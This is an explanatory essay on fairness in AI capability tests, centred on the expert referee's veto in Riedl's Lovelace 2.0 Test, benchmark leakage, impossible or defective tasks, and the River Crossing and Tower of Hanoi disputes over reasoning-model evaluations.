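# Expert referees and their veto in tests of AI ability

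## Why a free choice of tasks can make a test meaningless

A capability test of an AI system is a set of tasks together with a rule for deciding whether the system has completed them. Its purpose is to support a conclusion about more than those tasks. Someone who gives a language model two hundred programming problems usually wants to know how it would do on the programming work that people will bring to it later. The US standards agency NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed items of a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the potential items similar to them. Most readers want to know the generalized accuracy, but a test score gives the benchmark accuracy.

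Researchers usually test AI systems with a fixed benchmark, a list of tasks with known answers that every system attempts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits such benchmarks with much of the field's progress. Because the list never changes, anyone can repeat the measurement cheaply, and every system faces the same demands. He contrasts this with having human judges watch a system and score it, which he calls expensive, subjective and impossible to automate.

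A list that never changes can also leak. Developers collect training text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate, and a model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave models a few items from a benchmark and let them continue writing. Some models produced other items from the same benchmark, including the reference answers. One recent model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, produced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval along with their solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a list of 500 repair jobs on real open-source software, had a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement,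 for at least some tasks. Leaks may not show in the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, imagines a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, although the top models are simply those that trained on the website the problems came from.

Even a list that never leaks contains only the difficulties its writers thought of. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models scored above 90% on two standard collections of inference problems, in which the system must say whether one statement follows from another. The same models scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of a newer collection written to fool models of this kind.

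The newer collection came from an adversarial test, in which the evaluator looks for tasks the system will fail instead of using a fixed list. The evaluator chooses the tasks and, in some designs, also judges the results. On Dynabench, an online platform that Kiela and colleagues built for such tests, a person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once, and tries again. In the platform's first four subject areas, between 33% and 44% of the examples fooled the model and then passed a check by other people. The method is good at finding weaknesses, but these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the writers were looking for failures. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that adversarial examples can overemphasise rare events, and that their writers may keep returning to a few known flaws.

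### Turing's free questioner

The best-known proposal for testing machine intelligence already let the interrogator ask anything. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's answer might be.

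Turing's interrogator sees only text and cannot ask for practical demonstrations, so a machine is not penalised for its looks. Turing set no limit on the questions themselves. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion of the game, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite wondered whether the questions would have to be sums. Turing replied that the jury could ask anything. He also thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

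These rules allow unfair questions. The only restraint on the interrogator is the presence of a human in the game. Suppose the interrogator asks both hidden parties for next week's lottery numbers. Both will say they can't supply them, and the interrogator will have used up a question without learning which is which. This discourages impossible questions from anyone who wants to guess correctly, but nobody rejects such questions, and it doesn't restrain an interrogator whose mind is already made up. In the broadcast, Turing addressed this last problem by having each jury judge many times and sometimes deal with a real man, so that its members could not answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

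Turing also had to deal with questions that a given machine is bound to fail. Results in mathematical logic, one of them his own, show that for any digital computer someone can construct a yes-or-no question that it will answer wrongly or never answer. The question concerns the behaviour of a second machine, related to the first in a particular way. A well-informed critic could use such questions to defeat every machine, one at a time. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits, and that people are wrong too often themselves to take much pride in a machine's errors. He had already raised the issue of fairness in a 1947 lecture, saying that observers overlook a mathematician's blunders and give him another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot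 takes his basic message to be that computers should not be held to a higher standard than people.

### The argument for a referee

In many adversarial tests, an evaluator sets tasks and only an AI system attempts them, so the evaluator loses nothing by setting an impossible task. One remedy is to add a referee, separate from both the evaluator and the system, who can veto a proposed task so that it does not count. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) gave this power to an expert in the kind of work the evaluator asks for.

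A referee who wants more than an opinion can look for a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, but often there is none. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found a human baseline in 49. Only one of those 49 reports gave the time limit for its human participants.

The case for having a referee at all can be set out in four steps:

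1. A failure is evidence about a system only if success was possible.
2. An evaluator who wants failures gains from tasks that nobody can do.
3. The evaluator may not know that a task is impossible.
4. So someone else must check that each task is feasible.

Two imaginary systems show why the first premise holds. The strong one completes 90% of feasible tasks and the weak one 30%. An evaluator gives both the same hundred tasks, and the table shows the number each should complete on average.

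| Tasks in the test | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feasible | 90 | 30 |
| 50 feasible, 50 impossible | 45 | 15 |
| 100 impossible | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the test cannot show which system is better. A failure on a single impossible task is just as uninformative, because both systems are certain to fail and the odds of which one is being tested stay the same. On a feasible task, the weak system fails with probability 0.7 and the strong one with probability 0.1, so after one failure an observer who does not know which system is being tested should multiply the odds that it is the weak one by seven. The scores in the middle row still rank the systems correctly, but a reader who takes them at face value will think that the strong system fails at more than half of what people ask of it.

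An adversarial test can reverse the difference between two systems as well as hide it, because the systems need not receive the same tasks. Suppose a strong system solves 90% of feasible tasks and a weak one solves 30%. If 70 of the strong system's hundred tasks are impossible and all of the weak system's hundred are feasible, the strong system's expected score is 27 and the weak system's is 30.

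An impossible request can reveal something, since a good system will admit defeat where a poor one invents an answer. But the evaluator is then setting a different task, which is to recognise that the request cannot be met, and people can do that. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness declines a request for a sonnet. The evaluator has to decide beforehand that declining counts as success.

Successes on near-impossible tasks deserve suspicion too. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden grading code required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem statement did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information from the software's release notes, so a pass like this is better evidence of leakage than of skill.

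Organisers of adversarial contests take the second premise, which concerns incentives, seriously. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a competition in which each team wrote a hundred questions about short passages of text, and the winner was the team that fooled the model most often. The organisers counted only validated errors; otherwise, a team could have won with questions that have no answer in the passage. The annotators who wrote the inference problems for *Adversarial NLI* (2019) worked under a similar rule: an example had to mislead the model, but another person still had to classify it correctly. The paper acknowledges that this verification step probably makes the method more expensive than a fixed list. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking one such example at close to a dollar, against about fifty cents for one in an older, non-adversarial collection.

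The temptation to set impossible tasks grows as systems improve, because failures on fair tasks become harder to find while impossible tasks remain as easy to write as before. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, fewer than one in ten of the paid writers' attempts produced a verified error. In another project that Kiela and colleagues cite, writers needed more time per valid example when they faced stronger models.

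Choosing evaluators of good character does not remove the need for a referee, because people with good motives can also write faulty tasks. This is the third premise, and it has the most evidence behind it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) set out to collect tasks that are easy for people but that leading models fail. The team kept a candidate only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it and reviewers judged that people could easily solve it without special knowledge. Four people who had not seen the task before then tried each one with pen and paper. Of 315 tasks, 64 fell short of the required three correct solutions out of four. Careless slips explain some of these failures, but if every person had a 90% chance of solving every task, only about 5% of tasks would fall short by chance, compared with the actual 20%. A further audit removed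 another 115 tasks, together with the variants built on them, for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. In total, the team discarded more than half of the tasks it had written, even though nobody on it wanted impossible tasks.

Answer keys in specialist subjects can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A system that reasoned correctly on those questions would have lost the mark.

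Part of the trouble is that a search for tasks a system fails also collects faulty tasks. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tasks are impossible. A system that solves half of the feasible tasks fails 525, and about one in ten of those failures comes from an impossible task. A system that solves 98% of the feasible tasks fails only 69, and impossible tasks make up 72% of those failures. An evaluator who keeps whatever a very good system gets wrong will therefore end up with mostly bad tasks, even without intending to. OpenAI found this when it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Faults made 59.4% of them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken.

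The two middle premises imply different requirements for the checker. Because evaluators may want failures, the checker should have no stake in the result. Because evaluators may be honestly mistaken, the checker must also know something they do not, or at least read the task without the intended answer already in mind. A neutral bystander can easily fail to meet this second requirement.

The argument also leaves the word "possible" undefined. Most adults could not produce a proof that takes a specialist a week, so a referee needs to know whose abilities set the limit before ruling on it. The referee must then judge whether those people could do a task that perhaps none of them has tried. A referee who judges wrongly may reject the one task that would have exposed a real weakness.

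## The referee in the Lovelace 2.0 Test

Riedl's test replaced an older one that he thought no machine could pass. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that Turing's game rewards programmers for tricks. They wanted evidence of originality, and named their test after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". A system passes their Lovelace Test if it produces an output through processes it can repeat, not through a hardware fault, and its designer cannot explain how it did so. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), add that such an explanation has to appeal to the system's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

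Riedl objected that anyone able to build a system could, given enough time, also explain its output. He thought this held even for systems that learn, because the designer can deduce which data led to the output. The objection looks weaker for today's large neural networks, because their designers know the training method and the data but usually cannot trace one sentence through billions of numbers. Whether they can "explain" the sentence depends on how much detail an explanation needs. This fits Riedl's second complaint, that the old test has no clear or measurable parameters, which his university, Georgia Tech, reported in November 2014.

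Bringsjord was content with a test that no machine might ever pass, and according to Vice, that was his aim. Riedl wanted to compare systems, which is impossible if every system fails the test. His version lets the evaluator choose the tasks freely, so it needs the referee to keep it passable.

### The four conditions

In the Lovelace 2.0 Test, a person asks the system to make something and sets requirements for it. Riedl calls the system agent *a*, the thing it makes artifact *o*, the kind of thing *t*, the set of constraints *C*, the evaluator *h* and the referee *r*. The agent passes if and only if:

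1. *a* creates an artifact *o* of type *t*;
2. *o* conforms to the constraints *C*, each of which can be any criterion that natural language can express;
3. *h*, who picked both the type and the constraints, accepts *o* as a genuine example of *t* that meets every constraint;
4. *r* determines that the combination of *t* and *C* is not impossible.

In Riedl's example, the evaluator asks for a story about a boy who falls for a girl. Aliens must kidnap him, and she must then save the world with a talking cat as her helper. Here *t* is a story, and *C* contains the plot events and the cat. The evaluator checks that the result is a story and that it includes everything in *C*. Riedl excludes aesthetic judgements, such as whether the story is good. He says the constraints make the test "Google-proof", since the agent is unlikely to find a ready-made story that fits them all.

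The evaluator knows that a machine is doing the work, and Riedl invites evaluators to choose constraints they expect the machine to fail. They can repeat the test with more or harder constraints. In this adversarial test, the evaluator also judges the results, and there is no human player whose answers could show that a request was unfair. Only the fourth condition protects the machine from impossible requests.

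### How hard is too hard

The wording of that condition differs between versions of the paper. In one, the referee must determine the combination "to not be impossible", which Riedl says prevents requests that are "impossible to meet even by humans". Georgia Tech used a similar phrase, "not an impossible standard". In another version, the combination must "not be unrealistic for an average human", a wording that Franceschelli and Musolesi reproduce. The referee in that version is there to prevent requests that are "extremely difficult to meet even by humans".

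These are three different thresholds, and a request can pass one and fail the next:

| Request | Possible for someone? | Less than extremely difficult? | Realistic for an average person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story with the aliens and the cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A four-voice fugue on a given tune | Yes | Yes, for trained musicians | No |
| A 50,000-word novel without the letter *e* | Yes | No | No |
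| A 17-syllable haiku that names all twelve months | No | No | No |

The novel is possible because Ernest Vincent Wright published one, *Gadsby*, in 1939. The haiku is impossible because the names of the months alone take 29 syllables. The fugue is the hardest to judge. Music students write fugues for examinations, so a referee who asks only whether the task is possible must allow the request, while one who has the average person in mind must veto it. The middle threshold gives no clear answer until somebody specifies which humans it refers to.

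The average-person threshold fits the rest of the proposal best, because Riedl asks agents to create only at an amateur level. In an interview for Slate's *How Creative Is Your Computer?*, he said he did not want to confuse intelligence with skill. The average person can play Pictionary but cannot produce a Picasso, "so we shouldn't demand superintelligence from our AIs." One of his sample requests is a picture of a man holding a penguin. Most adults would draw it clumsily, but well enough for a viewer to recognise both figures, which is all the request requires.

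If the finished work only has to meet an amateur standard, requests need to be limited to what an amateur could do. Any criterion that can be expressed in natural language can be a constraint, so an evaluator could ask for a man holding a penguin, painted as well as Picasso would have painted him. The ban on aesthetic judgement does not clearly exclude this request, because the request makes the painting's quality a constraint. A referee who vetoes only impossible requests would have to allow it, since Picasso could have done it.

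Walsh (2022), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, describes Lovelace 2.0 without the referee and uses the pass mark to limit what the evaluator can demand. In his account, the agent passes if the judge finds its artifact as novel and creative as an average unskilled human's. This lowers the quality an evaluator can demand but does not rule out contradictory constraints, which an unskilled human could not meet either. It also asks the judge to assess novelty and creativity, whereas Riedl wanted a simple check against a list of constraints.

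Riedl's choice of referee fits the average-person threshold less well. He wants an expert on *t*, who vetoes requests on the basis of "what is known about *t*". An expert on fugues knows whether a given tune will support one, but that doesn't tell the expert what an untrained person could write, and years of training may make this harder to judge.

### Why the referee judges the whole request

Riedl has the referee rule on the combination of the type *t* and the constraints *C*. The type must be included because the same constraint can be easy to meet in one type and impossible in another. Naming all twelve months is easy in a story but impossible in a 17-syllable haiku, even though the haiku form and the constraint are each reasonable on their own.

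Constraints can also conflict. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 language models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints each. The constraints came from a pool of 36 types, and a program screened out combinations that no text could satisfy. Some conflicts are obvious, such as a ban on the letter *e* together with an instruction to include the word "telephone". Others are easier to miss, such as a ban on digits together with an instruction to write a numbered list.

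The hardest conflicts to notice involve three or more constraints. Suppose an evaluator asks for a text of exactly 50 words, in six sentences, with at least ten words in each sentence. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but no text can meet all three, because six sentences of ten words already make 60. A referee who compared the constraints two at a time would approve this request.

Conflicts become more common as a request gains constraints. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of the combinations it drew with four constraints and about 98% of those with twelve. Four constraints form six pairs that could conflict, and twelve form 66. These rates would not carry over to stories, because many of Vasileva's constraints fix the same few features of a text, such as the number of sentences, while a story can include both a love affair and an alien abduction. An evaluator also chooses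 constraints deliberately instead of drawing them. The increase in conflicts still matters for Lovelace 2.0, because each round adds a constraint and the later rounds distinguish strong systems from each other.

A request can also become unrealistic without containing a contradiction. If an average person has a 90% chance of meeting each of twelve constraints, and the chances are independent, that person has only a 28% chance of meeting all twelve. A program that looks for contradictions would approve the request, and the referee would still have to decide whether a 28% chance of success makes it realistic.

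### How one impossible request changes the score

Riedl turns the test into a measurement by using a set *H* of evaluators. Each evaluator gives the agent a series of tests, the *k*th of which has *k* constraints, and stops after the first failure. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of the test at which evaluator *i* stops, and |*H*| is the number of evaluators, then

score = (Σ *n<sub>i</sub>*) / |*H*|.

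Riedl describes the result as the mean number of tests passed, but it is one higher than that, because *n<sub>i</sub>* is the test that the agent failed and the agent passed only *n<sub>i</sub>* − 1. This adds one point to every system's score and doesn't change their order.

Suppose three evaluators stop an agent at tests 4, 6 and 1, and the third does so by setting an impossible first constraint. The score is 11/3, or 3.67. If the referee vetoes that constraint and the third evaluator starts again with a fair one, the agent may get much further. For this case, the table uses an assumed result of test 8. It also shows a third case, in which the evaluator drops out after the veto.

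| Treatment of the impossible request | Stopping points | Score | Mean number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a failure | 4, 6, 1 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Veto, and the third evaluator drops out | 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Veto, and the third evaluator starts again | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 5 |

One impossible request can have a large effect because a failure ends the series, so the agent also loses every later round it would have passed with that evaluator. On a fixed list of a hundred tasks, one impossible item lowers a system's score by at most one point in a hundred. A larger panel reduces the effect of an occasional mistake. With thirty evaluators, losing seven rounds with one of them would lower the score by only about 0.23.

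A larger panel does not help if all the evaluators make such mistakes at the same rate. An agent that meets 90% of feasible requests, regardless of how many constraints they have, stops at test 10 on average when every request is feasible. If one request in ten is impossible, its chance of passing each test falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and its average stopping point to about 5.3. A perfect agent, which would otherwise never stop, would then stop at test 10 on average, and its score would depend only on how often the evaluators ask for the impossible. Scores therefore depend more on the referee as systems improve.

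The number of constraints is also a rough measure of difficulty. An evaluator could count the aliens story as one constraint, three or four, and the first constraint in a series may be harder than the next five together. Two evaluators' stopping points are comparable only if they divide their requests in similar ways, and Riedl gives no rule for dividing them.

He also admits that he gives no score at which an agent counts as intelligent. In the Slate interview, he allows an evaluator to stop because the agent has shown enough intelligence. The formula then has no value for *n<sub>i</sub>*, since the agent has not failed any test.

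### What Riedl leaves open

The first gap is that Riedl does not make clear what happens after a veto. He writes that the referee can "veto judge inputs", which suggests that the request is dropped and the evaluator tries another. But the referee's approval is also one of the four conditions for passing. If that condition is read literally, an agent that receives an impossible request does not pass, which is what the referee was supposed to prevent. The scores of 3.67, 5 and 6 in the example all come from an agent of the same ability, and it is unclear from Riedl's text which score is right.

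He also does not say when the referee rules. If the ruling comes after the agent's attempt, the referee may have to call a request impossible after seeing the finished work. The work would prove the request was possible, but the agent would still not pass under the fourth condition. The ruling could stand under the average-person threshold, because a machine's success does not show what an average person can do.

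Riedl asks for the referee's expert opinion and does not require evidence for it, such as a person's attempt at the task. An evaluator cannot appeal a veto. There is only one referee, so the rules do not cover disagreements between experts, though experts on poetry might well disagree about what an average person can write. These gaps are understandable in a short workshop paper, but anyone who runs the test has to fill them, and their choices will affect the scores.

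### The labour involved, and attempts so far

Franceschelli and Musolesi call Lovelace 2.0 an effective way to measure creativity, because it produces a number and applies in principle to any field. But they object that it requires "massive human intervention" and so cannot serve as an automatic evaluation. In the small example above, three evaluators who stop at tests 4, 6 and 8 must examine 18 artifacts and check 67 constraints. The referee must rule on 19 requests, including the impossible one.

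The evaluator is free to choose *t*, the type of artifact, so the full test needs several referees, or one on call for each field. Riedl's list of possible artifacts includes paintings, poems, stories and architectural designs, and few people are experts on all of them. Riedl also describes a limited form of the test with a single type of artifact, for which one expert would be enough.

Reusing requests would also reduce the referee's work. Riedl told Slate that testers could record an evaluator's requests and put them to many different AIs. The referee would then need to rule on each request only once, and all the systems would face the same requests. But developers could train their systems on a fixed list of requests.

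Noever and Ciolino (2022) borrowed part of the test in *The Turing Deception*. They gave ChatGPT Riedl's request about the boy, the aliens and the cat, and printed the story it wrote. They did not go on to set progressively harder constraints, and nobody acted as referee. In their account, which also draws on older ideas, the judge assesses whether the system's workings can be explained, or whether the output is valuable, novel and surprising.

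No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full test on current models, and neither of the two that come closest used a referee. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, restates all four of Riedl's conditions, including the referee, but her experiment asked 46 students of cognitive or computer science to tell which finished pictures were by human artists and which were by DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They were right 75% of the time when they saw a human and a machine picture side by side, and 46% when they saw one picture alone. The students set no constraints, so there was nothing for a referee to rule on. For future work, Gajewska suggests giving a judge's constraints to both the image generator and a person, then letting the judge compare the results. The person's attempt would give some evidence of whether the request was fair.

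Vasileva's experiment is closer to Riedl's scoring rule, because the number of constraints rises from one to twelve. A program generated the tasks and other programs checked the answers, with no human evaluator. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. It met all the constraints at least half the time when there were six or fewer. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. A screening program did one part of the referee's job by removing contradictory requests before any model saw them, but it could not determine whether an average person would manage the remaining ones.

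## What it means for a task to be beyond humans

Riedl's referee has to remove requests that people could not meet, but "people could not do this" can mean at least six things. The task may contradict itself, or the answer key may be wrong. The test may allow too little time. Perhaps nobody has done the task yet, or only a handful of specialists can do it, or most specialists can but the average adult cannot. Each case needs different evidence, and a referee should not rule the same way on all of them.

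### Six ways a task can be out of reach

Some tasks have no solution. For example, if three cups are on a table and one is upside down, no one can get all three upright by turning over exactly two at a time. Each move changes the number of upside-down cups by two or leaves it the same, so the number stays odd and never reaches zero. Only a proof like this one can establish that a task is logically impossible, because a hundred failed attempts could just mean that the solution is hard to find.

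A task is defective if a correct answer cannot reliably pass it. In 1841 Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a problem that described a ship's cargo, tonnage, destination and wind, then asked for the captain's age. If the answer key gives 42, someone who replies that the information is insufficient will lose the mark. A referee can look for defects by writing down an answer that competent people agree is right and checking whether it would pass.

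Other tasks are possible for people, but not under the conditions of the test. Most adults could copy out a telephone directory, but not in an hour. For these tasks, the referee can calculate the minimum time or space a correct answer needs, or loosen the limit and see whether people succeed.

The remaining cases depend on who attempts the task. A task counts as never yet done if a search finds no example and nobody has proved it impossible. This label is always provisional. For example, nobody had run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did in May 1954. A task belongs to a few specialists if there are documented examples but most people trained in the field would fail. To show that a task is beyond the average adult, the referee needs results from a sample of adults and must decide how many of them have to succeed.

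A human-parity test checks whether a system can do what people can do, so a failure counts against the system only if the reference group would have succeeded. If a system cannot write a four-voice fugue, it cannot do everything a trained composer can, but it may still be able to do everything an average adult can. The table shows how to rule on a failure under two human-parity claims and in a test of how far a system's abilities reach.

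| Kind of task | Evidence | Parity with average adults | Parity with specialists | How far abilities reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | A proof that no answer meets the requirements | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| Defective | A correct answer that the grading may reject | Repair or veto | Repair or veto | Repair or veto |
| Impossible under the conditions | The least time or length needed exceeds the limit | Loosen the limit or veto | Loosen the limit or veto | Allow if the system could finish within the limit |
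| Never yet done | No known example, and no proof of impossibility | Veto | Veto | Allow |
| Done by a few specialists | Documented examples, but most of the field would fail | Veto | Allow only if those few are the reference group | Allow |
| Beyond the average adult | Too few adults in a sample succeed | Veto | Allow if specialists succeed | Allow |

The ruling is the same for every claim only in the first two rows, so an evaluator must state the claim before the referee can rule on any of the others.

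### River Crossing with six pairs

Logically impossible tasks can get into serious research unnoticed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by a team at Apple in June 2025, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They ran each model 25 times at each size and used a simulator to check every move, marking the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

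In the study's River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups. The original version of the study included groups of six or more pairs, which cannot all cross in a three-seat boat.

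The puzzle is an old one with new characters. It first appeared around the year 800, in a collection attributed to the scholar Alcuin, and later versions featured jealous husbands. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, gives the smallest boat that allows a solution:

- two seats for up to three pairs;
- three seats for four or five pairs;
- four seats for six or more pairs.

The limit of five pairs for a boat with three seats can be checked by hand. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat can then legally carry either one complete pair or a load that includes every agent on its bank, which is possible only if there are three or fewer. Any other load leaves an actor with a rival agent.

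All the agents start on the near bank. The first boatload of agents can complete at most three pairs on the far bank, by joining their three actors, who have already crossed. Somebody must then bring the boat back. If all three agents return, they undo their crossing, so a complete pair has to return, which leaves two pairs on the far bank. With five pairs, the three agents now on the near bank can cross together, but with six pairs there are four agents and the boat has only three seats. Sending another pair over only restores the previous position, so six pairs can never finish crossing.

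With a fourth seat, any number of pairs can cross. Two pairs go over, one pair returns, and they repeat this until everyone is across.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out the impossible cases on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote with the AI model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, he meant it as a joke and it was full of errors, but Efimova's result shows that he was right about the boat. His claim that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" was less well supported, because he presented no River Crossing answer in which a model had done so. However, a model that did recognise that a problem was unsolvable could not have scored, since the instructions demanded a list of moves.

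In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They explained that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. In their reply, they did not acknowledge that the dropped cases had no solution, but they made a good argument for their main finding. Performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, made its first illegal move there after about four crossings.

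So the scores of zero at six pairs and above provide no information about the models, but the failures at three pairs still count. The original results mixed these avoidable failures with the unavoidable ones, which made the collapse look better supported than it was.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. They ran ten trials per setting, with two to 100 pairs and boats with two to four seats. The model reliably solved the largest case, 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, especially five.

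These results make sense given how the puzzle works. With a four-seat boat, the routine for moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but every round trip is the same. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, every solution must include one specific sequence, in which three actors wait alone on the far bank and their agents cross together to join them. A referee who judged difficulty by the number of pairs would have wrongly expected the 100-pair puzzle to be harder.

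Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go too far when they trace the original failures to the unsolvable cases. The Apple team's models had also failed at three pairs with two seats, a solvable setting that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled with little trouble. That difference must come from the model or the way the researchers ran it. Ten trials are also few, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The paper's discussion even repeats a version of the original mistake by treating puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats as solvable.

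Other researchers have avoided the puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Tower of Hanoi, another of the Apple team's puzzles, because it has a solution at every size.

### When a correct answer is too long

The conditions of a test can still make Tower of Hanoi impossible. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the full list of moves and limited the models' output to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

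| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | No |

On this estimate, a referee should not count a puzzle with 13 or more disks under these rules. Unlike the river puzzle with six pairs, though, it can be solved under different conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves, without a mistake. A person making one move per second without stopping would need about 12 days.

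In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain why their models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer uses only a small part of it. Lawsen, who also noticed this, suggested that the models were cutting their answers short by choice, and cited one that had stopped to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues replied that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came after only 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. Cutting an answer short does not easily explain this, because it means leaving out moves and does not require making illegal ones.

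Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The answers were short, yet the model still failed consistently at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed their moves, they struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. These results make it unlikely that answer length caused the failures at eight disks.

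Lawsen also tried a different format, asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They were usually right in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Whether this counts as solving the puzzle again depends on the claim. A program is enough for a user who wants a solution. But Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long procedure step by step, and standard programs for this puzzle probably appear in the training data. Even when they put the algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point.

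For a human-parity test, the referee would need to know how well people do the task, and none of the three papers measured this. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and someone who gets each move right 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of writing them all out without an error. The solution fits easily within the models' output limit, but the puzzle may still be beyond the average adult if a single slip means failure.

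The models in this dispute were current in 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so eight disks is not evidence of a limit on AI today.

### Novels without the letter e

Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby*, a 50,000-word novel without the letter *e*, is a good test of these distinctions. Georges Perec did the same in French with *La Disparition* in 1969, and Gilbert Adair then translated Perec's novel into English, again without an *e*. Three people have met the request or come very close, so it is not logically impossible. Nor is it defective, since a simple program can search a text for the letter. If the test allowed only one afternoon, the task would be impossible under the conditions, even for Wright. With enough time, it belongs among the tasks that a few specialists have done.

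A referee who has never heard of these books might well conclude that nobody could write one, since the rule excludes "the", "he", "she" and most regular past tenses. In a test of parity with average adults, the referee's veto would be correct, but the reason for it would be wrong. In a test of parity with the most accomplished novelists, the veto itself would be wrong. One existing book is enough to disprove the referee's conclusion, though failing to find any would not have confirmed it.

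### Which people count

The choice of reference group can matter more than the referee's knowledge of the task. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) introduced a scheme called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks). Their ratings of particular systems date from 2023 and are now outdated, but their choice of comparison is still useful. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

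The word "skilled" makes these levels much harder to reach. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in a hundred has a skill, a system at the median of that group is better than about 99.5% of all adults. Under this scheme, a referee should allow a request for a fugue, because the system is compared only with people who can write one.

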